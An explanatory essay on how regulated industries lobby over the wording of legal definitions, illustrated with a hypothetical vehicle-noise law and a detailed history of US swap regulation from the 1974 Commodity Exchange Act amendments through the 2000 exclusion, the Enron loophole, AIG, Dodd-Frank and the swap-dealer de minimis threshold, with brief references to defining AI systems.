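# How industries have shaped the legal definitions of derivatives, drones, genetically modified organisms and AI systems

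## What a legal definition decides, and how a regulated firm can move it

A legal definition is a clause that fixes what a term means in a particular law. A law that makes firms test, license, label or report what they do applies only to the things and people its definitions cover. Firms that expect a new law therefore lobby over its definitions as well as its duties. Over the past four decades, they have lobbied over the definitions of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), drones, genetically modified crops and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

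A law's *scope* is the set of products, activities or firms it applies to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) divides scope into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, and where and when it applies. It also distinguishes the clause that states the scope ("this law applies to motor vehicles") from the clause that defines the term ("'motor vehicle' means..."), which readers easily confuse. A lobbyist can change whom the law binds by getting the definition changed, without altering the scope clause or any duty.

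That edit can be worth more to a firm than a softer duty, because getting out of scope saves the whole cost of the duty rather than part of it. The firm also avoids the legal fees, the record-keeping, the risk of fines and whatever a later legislature adds to the same law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for firms that break the rules.

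Firms sometimes try to qualify for a different legal category because it carries lighter burdens. Pollman (2019) recounts in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* that the music-streaming company Pandora bought a terrestrial radio station, hoping to change its legal category and pay lower royalties.

### Four places to change the scope

Suppose people complain of sleepless nights, and a legislature responds by banning the sale of any motor vehicle louder than 75 decibels. The law defines a motor vehicle as "a self-propelled vehicle for use on land".

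The statute is the obvious place to fight over a definition's wording, but it rarely settles every question. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the US Congress has long delegated much of its lawmaking to federal agencies, which turn broad statutes into specific rules. An agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, and must consider them before issuing the final version. A transport agency might decide by rule that an electric bicycle counts as self-propelled. It might also publish guidance, such as a letter or a set of questions and answers, explaining that it does not regard mobility scooters as motor vehicles. Guidance usually lacks the force of a rule, but firms plan around it, and an agency can issue or withdraw it quickly. A court may also have to decide whether a ride-on lawnmower is a "vehicle".

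A regulated firm can try to change a definition by lobbying legislators, filing comments with the agency, asking it for a favourable letter, or suing. If one approach fails, it can try another. A clause in a statute normally stands until the legislature amends it or a court strikes it down, but a favourable letter may not last after the official who signed it leaves office.

### The recurring moves

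Vehicle makers who dislike the noise law might start by asking for a *carve-out*, a clause that removes a named thing from a definition that would otherwise cover it. An example is "Motor vehicle does not include agricultural vehicles." The request is reasonable because tractors mostly work far from where people sleep, but the clause could also exempt quad bikes sold as farm equipment.

A *threshold* is a number (a weight, a sum of money, an engine size) above which a law applies. Suppose the bill covers engines above 50 cubic centimetres and the makers persuade the committee to raise the threshold to 125. The law would then not cover many small motorcycles, which may be the ones that keep people awake, and the makers would not have had to argue in public that those motorcycles are quiet.

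A *purpose test* defines a thing by what it is used for or intended for. A definition limited to vehicles "intended for use on public roads" excludes dirt bikes, even one whose owner rides it through town. The outcome then depends largely on whose intention counts. If it is the maker's, a sticker reading "off-road use only" may be enough to exclude the bike.

Makers can also ask the drafters to list methods. A *method-based definition* depends on how a thing was made, for instance "a vehicle built with a petrol or diesel engine". This exempts electric cars, which seems fair if the complaint is engine noise, but it also exempts a motorcycle with a loud gas turbine. The alternative is a *result-based definition*, which depends on the properties of the finished thing, however it was made, such as "any land vehicle above a certain power". A *capability-based definition* depends on what a thing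 can do, usually as shown by tests, so the noise law would cover any vehicle that can exceed 75 decibels at full throttle on a test track. Usage of this last label varies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes limits on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, as "capability-based". Such a limit is better described as a threshold on an input, since it only indirectly tracks what the model can do.

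A firm can also exploit a requirement that no human take part. If a definition changes from "self-propelled" to "propelled solely by a motor, without effort from the rider", a moped maker can escape it by adding pedals that hardly anyone will use. Yew and colleagues expect firms to do the same with AI by adding "human veneers", which means placing a person over an automated system and arguing that the system no longer acts autonomously. This may not reduce the harm at all, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

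Lobbyists make all these changes before the text is final. *Avoidance by redesign* comes afterwards, when a firm changes a product, contract or company structure so that it falls outside the definition but still does the same job. Under the noise law, one maker might bring out a 124-cubic-centimetre engine, and another might lease its motorcycles because the ban covers only sales. If the law exempts firms that sell fewer than 500 vehicles a year, a third might split itself in two. Yew and colleagues describe a real case in which Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a "light truck" rather than a "passenger car", which put it under less burdensome US environmental requirements.

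Legislators have two standard responses. An *anti-evasion clause* lets a regulator treat a redesigned product as if the definition still covered it, with or without pedals. A *delegated update* lets an agency change a definition or threshold without a new statute, so it could lower the threshold from 125 back to 50 once products at 124 appear.

### Regulatory arbitrage and regulatory capture

Scholars treat avoidance by redesign as a form of *regulatory arbitrage*. In the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's standard account, as Pollman summarizes it, parties restructure a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. Fleischer's example is a company that would run best if it incorporated in Delaware but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same, and the plan is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the extra transaction costs.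 Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, compares this with arbitrage in financial markets, where a trader profits when identical goods sell at different prices; in regulatory arbitrage, the law creates the price difference. Fleischer lists five constraints on the practice: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, lawyers' professional reputation, ethics, and politics. He thinks the professional and ethical constraints may be almost trivial in practice. The term originated in offshore finance, and Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, objects that some writers now apply it to all legal avoidance, which encourages the fatalist view that regulation never works.

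*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it; under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Carpenter and Moss argue that to establish capture, a scholar must give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that the industry acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. By that standard, one amended definition is almost never capture, though a series of them might be. Carpenter and Moss think observers diagnose capture far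 too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the outcome.

### How to tell whether lobbying changed a text

Olney's letter is an example of the weakest kind of evidence, which shows only what somebody wanted or expected. In disputes over definitions, this evidence usually consists of a firm's requests for changes in comment letters, testimony or marked-up drafts, many of which are never granted.

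A request is stronger evidence of influence if the text then matched it. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) compared the written comments of nearly 900 interest groups on the 2009 US health reform with the legislation that followed, partly by using plagiarism-detection software, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Groups that gave campaign contributions had more success, particularly with senators' amendments in committee. Agency rules show a similar pattern. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* summarises work by Carpenter and other scholars on more than 260,000 comments about rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. Agencies were more likely to adopt text from the comments of wealthier organisations, and the researchers attribute much of that advantage to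 legal and technical skill.

A match can still mislead, because the firm and the drafter may both have copied a third document, or the drafter may have decided on the change before the letter arrived. But if the makers asked for wording as odd as "125 cubic centimetres, excluding sidecars" and the final law contains exactly that phrase, coincidence is hard to believe.

The strongest evidence is an official statement that the change was made to answer industry objections. It might appear in the explanation that an agency publishes with a final rule, or in a committee report (a California committee record on an AI bill, for instance, lists amendments made for opponents). The reader still has to check that the legal text changed. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments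 came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments, often ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. The lack of an official statement is weak evidence that industry had no influence, since much persuasion happens in meetings that leave no public record.

None of this shows that the change was bad. It is always possible that the first draft was too broad and the industry, knowing its own products, noticed first. Early drafts often are too broad. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed one hundred official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a sundial as AI. Schuett similarly objects that definitions covering any system able to achieve goals in the world include programs that merely play games.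 The invented noise law is also too broad, because "a self-propelled vehicle for use on land" includes a child's battery-powered car.

An amendment can reflect industry influence and also correct a flaw in the law, so it helps to compare what it exempts with the harm the law was meant to prevent. Exempting mobility scooters is a correction, even if the scooter makers wrote every word of it, because the scooters don't wake anyone. Raising the threshold to 125 cubic centimetres would exempt machines that do wake people, and that needs a better justification than the makers' cost figures.

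### What makes a definition robust

People who call a definition robust may mean any of four things, and a definition can pass one test while failing the others.

One sign that a definition has succeeded is that its text survived lobbying, so that what became law is more or less what the legislature or agency first proposed. On its own, this is weak evidence of success. If the noise law had covered only petrol and diesel engines from the start, the makers of turbine motorcycles would have had no reason to lobby, and the text would have passed unchanged.

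Another is that avoiding the definition was costly. Fleischer's constraints, above all transaction costs and anti-avoidance rules, can make it so, and so can the product itself. A moped maker can add pedals for very little, but a motorcycle maker that wants to get under a power limit has to sell a slower motorcycle, which customers will notice. Pollman adds that a firm can also lose public goodwill. London's transport authority refused Uber, the ride-hailing company, a new licence in 2017, citing among other things software that Uber companies had used to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber won the licence back in 2018, with conditions and for a shorter term than usual.

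A definition may also be robust because someone can repair it quickly after it fails. An agency with delegated power to update the definition can respond to the 124-cubic-centimetre engine without waiting for the legislature. But an agency friendlier to industry could use the same power to raise the threshold just as quickly, so a definition that is easier to repair can also be easier to weaken through lobbying.

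The last test is whether the definition covered the harm the law was aimed at without covering much else. It combines two of Schuett's requirements, that a definition be neither under-inclusive nor over-inclusive, and it is the hardest of the four tests to apply because people disagree about what the harm was. Schuett also wants definitions to be precise, so that a firm can tell whether it is covered. A precise threshold such as "above 125 cubic centimetres" lets an honest manufacturer check whether its engines are covered, but it also lets other manufacturers avoid the law by building engines right up to the limit.

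## How swaps left US derivatives law in 2000 and returned in 2010

### Futures, swaps and the over-the-counter market

A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell something on a later date at a price the parties agree on today. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a trader who promises to buy 5,000 bushels of corn at $2.20 each. If corn rises to $2.30, the trader makes $500. Futures trade on exchanges in standard sizes. A clearing house takes the opposite side of every trade, so traders don't have to worry about whether a stranger can pay.

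A swap can do a similar job by private agreement. For example, a company that has borrowed $100 million at a floating interest rate and fears that rates will rise can sign a swap with a bank. Every year the company will pay the bank 5% of $100 million, and the bank will pay the company the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate is 7%, the bank owes $7 million and the company owes $5 million, so the bank pays the $2 million difference. This cuts the company's interest bill from $7 million to $5 million. If the floating rate is 2%, the company pays its lender $2 million and the bank $3 million, again $5 million in total.

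The $100 million in the swap is the "notional amount". The company and the bank use it only to calculate the payments and never exchange it, so notional totals greatly overstate the money at stake. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the notional amount of the main types of interest-rate and currency derivatives at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, and their market value at $860 billion, about 3% of that.

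The company and the bank are trading "over the counter", meaning off any exchange. If the bank fails while rates are at 7%, there is no clearing house to pay the company instead.

The company could have bought much the same protection with interest-rate futures, and this similarity created a legal problem. In 1974 Congress amended the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US derivatives law, so that "commodity" covered almost anything on which people traded futures, including interest rates. Futures had to trade on an exchange approved by the CFTC, the new regulator, and a future traded anywhere else was illegal and unenforceable. But the Act never defined "futures contract". At the Treasury's request, Congress excluded most off-exchange trading in foreign currency and government bonds, in a provision known as the Treasury Amendment. Swaps hardly existed yet, so nobody asked Congress to exclude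 them.

### The exemptions of 1989 and 1993

By the late 1980s banks were selling swaps in large numbers, and a judge could in principle have ruled that they were illegal futures. The CFTC had no power to exempt contracts from the requirement that futures trade on an exchange, so in 1989 it issued a policy statement saying that it did not think most swaps belonged under futures regulation. It promised to leave a swap alone if the parties had tailored its terms individually, used no clearing house or exchange-style method of closing out the contract, entered into it as part of their line of business, and did not market it to the public.

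Congress gave the CFTC the power to grant exemptions in 1992, and in January 1993 the agency used it. The exemption listed types of swap, added "any other similar agreement", and set four conditions:

- Both parties had to be "eligible swap participants", such as banks, companies with more than $10 million in assets, or individuals with as much.
- The swap could not belong to an interchangeable class with standard economic terms.
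- Each party's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal.
- The parties could not trade it on a shared system where anyone could accept anyone else's offer.

The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. The conditions described how banks traded swaps in 1993, but trading practices soon changed. Jickling judges that by 2000 financial swaps still met only the condition about who could trade.

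The exemption also did not cover swaps on shares or corporate credit, which still relied on the 1989 policy statement. Congress had barred the CFTC from exempting futures on individual company securities, because an earlier agreement had divided such products between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Born's questions

In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a "concept release", a request for views that an agency issues before proposing any rule. The CFTC asked whether the 1993 conditions still suited a market with new users, more standard products, and proposals from firms for central trading and clearing. It cited a congressional audit that had identified 360 substantial losses among derivatives users. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a campaign group's account, describes the best-known loss of the period, when Orange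 County, California, lost $1.5 billion on derivative investments in 1994 and filed for bankruptcy. The CFTC left every existing exemption in force, promised that any new restriction would apply only to future deals, and said that it had "no preconceived result in mind".

The Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998) responded the same day with a joint statement by Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt, who had "grave concerns" and seriously questioned how far the CFTC's jurisdiction reached. Within a month they sent Congress a bill to temporarily stop the CFTC from regulating swaps. Born (1998), in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, objected that the bill would keep the agency from acting even in a market emergency.

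Members of Congress disagreed about what Born had done. In the transcript of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *H.R. 4062 — The Financial Derivatives Supervisory Improvement Act of 1998* (1998), the chairman, James Leach, says that even a hint of redefinition could call thousands of contracts into question. Maurice Hinchey finds the uproar puzzling, since the agency had only asked about a market that everyone agreed had changed. The industry sided with the Treasury. In October the Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998) denied that the CFTC had any authority over negotiated swaps.

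That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve brought its creditors together to rescue it. In October, Congress still froze the CFTC's rulemaking on swaps until the end of March 1999.

### The case for legal certainty

The Treasury and the banks disliked regulation, but they had a stronger argument, which was that a party losing money on a swap could try to escape its debt by claiming the swap was an illegal future. A company that owed its bank $50 million after interest rates moved would have a strong motive to make that claim in court. If it won, every similar contract would be in doubt, including those the bank had bought to balance this one. The worry had some basis, because in 1990 a federal court in New York had held that certain contracts for Brent crude oil were futures.

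An agency could not fully remove this risk, because later commissioners could withdraw what earlier ones had granted. The problem was worse for swaps on company securities. The CFTC had no power to make them lawful if they were futures, so calling them futures in order to supervise them would have made them illegal. Hawke, the Treasury under secretary who testified in July 1998, made this his main objection. He said the CFTC had presented its release as only a set of questions, but the questions made sense only if the agency believed that many swaps were futures.

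The 1993 conditions also discouraged safer trading, because a swap lost the exemption if it went through a clearing house, which protects each party against the other's default. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets argued that the law was holding back both clearing and electronic trading. The group's members were the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. They also argued that swap users were sophisticated, that most dealers already answered to a federal regulator directly or through an affiliate, and that nobody could plausibly use an interest-rate swap to manipulate interest rates.

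The claim that business would move abroad had weaker support. Hawke quoted testimony by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the dealers' trade body, that large parts of the US market had gone offshore after an earlier CFTC inquiry. He also cited reports from market participants that business was moving offshore again. The testimony and the reports both came from people who wanted the bill, and Hawke called some of the evidence anecdotal.

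The rest of the argument is sound, but it shows only that Congress needed to make swaps enforceable, which is less than the industry wanted. Congress could have done that in one clause and still let an agency require records, collateral or capital.

### What the industry asked for and what it got

The Working Group reported in November 1999. Born had left by then, and the CFTC's new chairman, William Rainer, signed the report with the others. A month earlier, Williams (1999), a White House economist, wrote in a memo, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, that the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences. The group unanimously recommended that Congress exclude financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act.

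The industry was already working on the bill. Representative Thomas Ewing, who would sponsor it, had invited interested parties to a working session in April 1999 and asked them for written material. The Foreign Exchange Committee's *Recommendations for Reform of the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) was one of the replies. When the bill neared a vote in October 2000, Ewing put the letters of support into the Congressional Record (Ewing, 2000, *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*). They came from ISDA and other trade associations, six large banks, the Chicago futures exchanges and the energy company Enron. In its letter, the Securities Industry Association listed what it had "consistently urged" Congress to do.

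President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on December 21, 2000, as part of a large spending bill. Readers can compare the Act's clauses with the requests using Cravath, Swaine and Moore's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2001), the law firm's memorandum for ISDA's members.

| Subject | Industry's request | Working Group's advice, 1999 | The Act, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
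| Financial swaps | Exclude them | Exclude them | Excluded |
| Enforceability | Guarantee it between eligible parties | Guarantee it | Guaranteed |
| Clearing | Remove the restrictions | Allow it through a regulated clearing house | Allowed through a regulated clearing house |
| Energy and metals | Exclude "certain non-agricultural commodities" | Do not exclude them | Exempted from most of the law |

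On the first three subjects, the match is little evidence of lobbying's influence, because the regulators had recommended the same thing. The industry may have persuaded the regulators first, as ISDA had been working on the question since 1988, but the Treasury had its own reasons.

The details of the Act often went further than the Working Group had suggested. The Group had advised Congress to consider excluding swaps by individuals only if they had at least $25 million in investments. The Act kept the old threshold of $10 million in assets and lowered it to $5 million for people managing a risk. It dropped the 1993 conditions on standard terms and creditworthiness, and it covered any "agreement, contract or transaction", so a deal no longer had to be a swap to qualify. It also barred the SEC from trying to prevent fraud in securities-based swaps by imposing record-keeping or reporting rules.

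Cravath, Swaine and Moore told ISDA's members that the new exclusion was "inherently more robust" than the old exemption, because only Congress could change it. This benefited the dealers, but it also meant that no agency could respond if the market changed again. The Working Group had already warned that some regulation might later become necessary.

### The Enron loophole

The evidence of industry influence is strongest for energy. The Working Group had advised against excluding commodities "with finite supplies", because a trader who corners the supply of a metal or a fuel can move its price. The Act got around this advice by dividing commodities into three categories. "Excluded" commodities were financial, such as interest rates and currencies. Agricultural commodities stayed under regulation. Everything else was an "exempt" commodity, which in practice meant energy and metals.

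Most of the law did not apply to private deals in exempt commodities between eligible parties, or to trades in those commodities between commercial firms on an electronic platform. The CFTC kept some powers against fraud and manipulation in both cases. But a separate clause covered any individually negotiated deal in a non-agricultural commodity made off a trading facility, and that clause did not preserve those powers.

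Rainer had objected to the energy exemption in a September 2000 letter, which Maloney (2000) read into the record in *Urging Leadership to Give H.R. 4541 Full Hearing*. He wrote that the exemption went against the Working Group's advice and that nobody had studied it. He added that most energy traders, unlike dealers in financial swaps, had no federal financial regulator. He also wrote that metals had a history of manipulation, including a copper case from 1995 and 1996 that ended in a record civil penalty, and that a regulator told to police fraud without the power to write rules would be "inadequately equipped".

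The companies that stood to gain supported the energy and metals provisions. Trade associations welcomed them in May in the Foreign Exchange Committee's *Industry Statement Supporting Legal Certainty Provisions of the Ewing Bill* (2000). In October, an "Energy Group" that included Enron, BP Amoco, Koch Industries and Goldman Sachs wrote to urge passage, as did Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay. Lay mentioned that Enron's electronic marketplace had handled more than $130 billion of trades in under a year. Trade press articles such as *Bid to close Enron loophole* later reported that Congress had inserted the provision at the request of Enron and other energy traders. The letters show support for the clause but not who wrote it. However, the text followed the industry's position against the regulators' written advice, so a shared source cannot explain why the two match.

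The exemption remained in force after Enron collapsed in 2001. By 2007, an exempt platform run by IntercontinentalExchange (ICE) was handling natural gas contracts with a notional value of $2.7 trillion a year, according to Jickling (2008), in *The Enron Loophole*. The CFTC regarded ICE and Nymex, the regulated exchange in New York, as economically a single market, but traders could exploit the difference in regulation. The hedge fund Amaranth lost more than $6 billion on natural gas in 2006, and a Senate investigation found that it had moved trades to ICE to avoid position limits on Nymex, as Energy Risk's *“Enron Loophole” will soon be closed* reported.

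The Senate panel concluded that Amaranth had distorted gas prices. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that federal financial agencies still said no new law was needed, but by October 2007 the CFTC was asking for more oversight of the platforms. Congress partly closed the gap in the 2008 Farm Bill, which let the CFTC regulate an electronic platform once the agency found that a contract there played a significant part in setting prices. The bill did not extend this authority to private energy swaps.

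### AIG and the dispute over blame

Pickel (2005), ISDA's chief executive, told the Senate that experience since 2000 showed no fundamental need to change the swap provisions. The fastest-growing product was the credit default swap, in which a seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a bond or loan defaults. In ISDA's surveys, the notional total of these swaps rose from under $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to about $62 trillion at the end of 2007.

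The insurance group AIG was one of the largest sellers of credit default swaps. At the end of 2007 a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, had sold protection on $527 billion of debt, including about $78 billion on packages that contained mortgage securities. Its contracts typically required little or no collateral at the start, but more if the debt lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. In 2008 both happened, and AIG could not raise the cash. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

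The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the 2000 Act had been "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. It argued that the Act had kept federal and state authorities from overseeing a market in which firms like AIG could sell enormous amounts of protection without setting money aside. The commission split on party lines, and three of its four dissenting members published their own list of ten essential causes, which did not include derivatives deregulation.

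There are good reasons to doubt that the exclusion was decisive. AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which failed to act in time. The group also had losses unrelated to swaps, of more than $20 billion, from a securities-lending business that had invested in mortgage bonds. Interest-rate swaps, the largest part of the excluded market, produced no failure on AIG's scale. Before 2000, nobody regulated credit default swaps as futures either. The CFTC could hardly have imposed collateral rules on AIG's contracts under the old law, since calling them futures might have made them illegal.

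The Act's main effect was probably to prevent regulators from responding as the credit swap market grew more than sixtyfold in seven years. Without a new statute, they could not develop a system of oversight, though the Act had not abolished a working one. It is impossible to know whether the CFTC or the SEC would have used the power to oversee these swaps, but most of the senior regulators had not wanted to in 1998.

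### The definition of 2010

As Congress considered new legislation after the crisis, ISDA defended the privately negotiated market. DerivSource reported that Pickel testified that customised contracts substantially benefited American companies. Congress nevertheless repealed the main exclusions of 2000 in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and brought swaps under regulation. The act required all swaps to be reported, many standard ones to be cleared, and dealers above a certain size to register. It also kept a clause protecting swaps from being void merely because they broke the terms of an exemption or a clearing rule.

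The new definition of "swap" has six branches, and a contract that fits any one of them is a swap unless an exclusion applies. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026) sets out three:

- Options of any kind on rates, currencies, commodities, securities or other economic interests.
- Contracts that pay according to an event or contingency with a potential economic consequence, the branch now at issue in lawsuits over prediction markets.
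- Exchanges of payments based on a rate or value that shift a financial risk from one party to the other without transferring ownership of the underlying asset.

The company's interest-rate swap fits the last of these. The company and the bank exchange payments based on an interest rate, the bank takes on the risk that the rate will rise, and neither buys anything. The same branch lists 22 examples, including interest-rate, weather and emissions swaps.

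Another branch covers any contract that is, or in future becomes, "commonly known to the trade as a swap". This catch-all can cover new contracts without a new statute or agency decision because it depends on what the market calls them. That is also its weak point, since dealers choose the names. The two remaining branches cover certain swaps based on securities and any combination of the other types.

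Without exclusions, this broad definition would cover many ordinary commercial contracts. For example, a farmer who sells next autumn's wheat to a mill at today's price has made a contract whose value depends on future prices. The Act therefore excludes sales of physical goods or securities for later delivery, provided the parties intend delivery to take place. This is a purpose test, and intent can be hard to prove. In 2012 the two agencies declined to give a bright-line test for when the parties to a forward sale of a security intend delivery.

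Most of the other exclusions cover products that fall under a different set of rules. Futures stay under futures law, and bonds and options on securities stay under securities law. The SEC regulates swaps on a single security or loan, or on a narrow group of securities, as "security-based swaps". In 2000, exclusion had often meant that no comparable rules applied.

The boundaries have remained uncertain. In 2026 the CFTC and SEC asked the public eleven questions about where to draw them, including when a contract that pays out on a share price is a swap and when it is an option. The demand for legal certainty has returned, but the question now is usually which rules apply.

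Dodd-Frank also required the CFTC to extend its definitions to transactions and entities "structured to evade" the new law. Under the rule the agency adopted in 2012, a deal that the parties wilfully structured to evade the law counts as a swap, even if they call it an "interest adjustment service". The CFTC considers whether the parties had a legitimate business purpose, and it must show that the evasion was wilful. The power is therefore best suited to sham paperwork, and much less useful against a firm that changes its product partly because of the cost of regulation.

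### The foreign exchange exemption

Dodd-Frank treated foreign exchange forwards and foreign exchange swaps as swaps unless the Treasury secretary determined in writing that they should not be treated that way, and that they were not a means of evading the law. A foreign exchange forward is an agreement to trade, say, $11 million for €10 million in three months. In a foreign exchange swap, two parties exchange currencies now and agree to reverse the exchange later at a set rate.

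The main lobby for an exemption was the Global Foreign Exchange Division, which bank trade associations in the United States, Europe and Asia had formed to represent the largest currency dealers. Companies that used foreign exchange swaps and forwards to protect their export earnings also supported the exemption. The Bank for International Settlements found in April 2010 that these contracts accounted for about $2.2 trillion of trading a day, more than half of all currency trading.

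The Treasury granted the exemption in November 2012. It reasoned that the parties know at the outset exactly what each will pay, that they exchange the currencies themselves, and that nearly all the contracts end within a year. The main risk is that one party pays and the other fails before paying in return. CLS, an international settlement bank, already dealt with much of that risk by releasing both payments together. The Treasury feared that compulsory clearing might disrupt a system that had kept working during the crisis.

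Opponents answered that the market had worked with substantial public help. When banks outside the United States could no longer get dollars in the swap market in 2008, the Federal Reserve supplied dollars through foreign central banks, with about $580 billion outstanding at the peak. This is a serious objection to the claim that the market was safe, but a weaker argument for clearing, because clearing protects traders against each other's default and does not supply dollars.

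The exemption was narrower than the one the Treasury had obtained for currencies in 1974. Parties still had to report their trades, and dealers had to follow conduct rules. The definition of a swap still covered currency options, as well as forwards that settle in cash without an exchange of currencies, so a dealer could not escape the rules by calling a bet on the exchange rate a forward.

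## The size threshold for swap dealers

The 2010 definition of a swap determines which contracts US derivatives law covers, and the same act's definition of "swap dealer" determines which firms carry the heaviest duties. A registered dealer must hold capital, run a formal risk-management programme, keep detailed daily trading records and follow rules on how it treats customers. A firm that sells the same swaps without registering must still follow the act's reporting and clearing rules, but it avoids most of the other duties. Because Congress had defined swaps so broadly, firms that wanted less regulation had more to gain from arguing about who was a dealer.

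Under the act, a firm is a swap dealer if it presents itself as one, makes a market in swaps, regularly enters into swaps for its own account in the ordinary course of business, or does anything that makes the trade commonly regard it as a dealer. Because this definition could cover a great many companies, Congress told the CFTC to exempt any firm that does only a "de minimis" amount of dealing, meaning too little to matter, and left the agency to decide how much that is.

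### A gas company with $5 billion of swaps

The CFTC measures a firm's dealing by adding up the notional amounts of the swaps it has dealt over the previous 12 months. For an energy swap, the notional amount is roughly the quantity of fuel multiplied by its price. If a gas company sells swaps on a billion units of gas to factories and power stations over a year, and gas costs $5 a unit, its total is $5 billion.

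| Threshold | Status | Does the gas company register? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Proposed in 2010 | Yes, at 50 times the limit |
| $3 billion | Planned in 2012, never applied | Yes |
| $8 billion | Applied from 2012, permanent since 2018 | No |

The company can't get under a threshold by splitting its business between two subsidiaries, because each must count the dealing of any unregistered affiliate under common control. Swaps that hedge the company's own physical gas don't count toward the threshold. If the price of gas rises to $10 a unit, the same billion units come to $10 billion, and the company has to register even at the highest threshold, although it is selling no more protection than before.

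### The end-users' campaign

Manufacturers, farm businesses and energy producers, which regulators call "end-users", use swaps mainly to manage the risks of their ordinary business. These end-users worried about two of the act's categories, "swap dealer" and "major swap participant". The second covers firms that are not dealers but hold swap positions large enough to endanger others.

The definition of the second category favored end-users because it excludes positions that hedge commercial risk. In June 2010, shortly before the act passed, Senate committee chairs Christopher Dodd and Blanche Lincoln also wrote to their House counterparts that Congress did not intend to regulate end-users under either category "just because they use swaps to hedge or manage the commercial risks" of their businesses.

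The CFTC's definition of a dealer still alarmed end-users. Commissioner Scott O'Malia voted against the final rule partly on their behalf, and his *Statement of Dissent* (2012) named Caterpillar, John Deere and ConAgra Foods among the companies that feared the agency would treat them as dealers. Registration would also have ended their right to keep their swaps out of clearing houses, because a swap dealer counts as a "financial entity".

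O'Malia based his argument on two similar phrases in the act. The definition covers a firm that enters into swaps in "an ordinary course of business", but excludes one that does so "not as a part of a regular business". The CFTC treated the phrases as essentially synonymous. O'Malia replied that when Congress uses different words, it normally means different things. In his reading, a tractor maker might buy swaps in the ordinary course of business, but the law excluded it because its regular business was selling tractors. He wanted the agency to consider what kind of company a firm was, as well as what it did with swaps.

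That reading would have given manufacturers a clear answer, but it would have been harder to apply to energy companies. Enron had both sold energy and run a large electronic marketplace, so a regulator would have had to decide which was its regular business. O'Malia recognised that some companies might abuse the exclusion, and thought the CFTC could use its anti-evasion powers against them.

The agency kept its focus on activities and gave end-users relief in other ways, including an exception for swaps that hedge physical commodities. O'Malia thought the exception was too narrow because it did not cover a manufacturer hedging its interest rates. He considered a higher de minimis threshold the most important and successful concession.

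### From $100 million to $8 billion

In December 2010 the CFTC and SEC proposed a limit of $100 million a year. The joint rule of 2012 raised it to $3 billion, with a phase-in period at $8 billion that was due to end in December 2017. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) explains that several commenters had suggested a limit of 0.001% of the US swap market, and that the agencies got $3 billion by multiplying that ratio by an estimate of the market's size, which must have been about $300 trillion. This is strong evidence that comments changed the number, because the regulators credited commenters with the formula.

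The evidence for $8 billion was weaker at first because the agencies had little data in 2012. They relied on figures for one type of credit swap, quarterly reports from banks, and the comment letters. The phase-in was meant to give the CFTC time to collect better information before the limit fell.

The planned reduction in the threshold never took effect. In December 2015, an explanatory statement accompanying a federal spending act directed the CFTC to set the threshold at $8 billion or more within 60 days. The agency instead postponed the reduction to the end of 2018, and then to the end of 2019. In June 2018, it proposed making the $8 billion threshold permanent.

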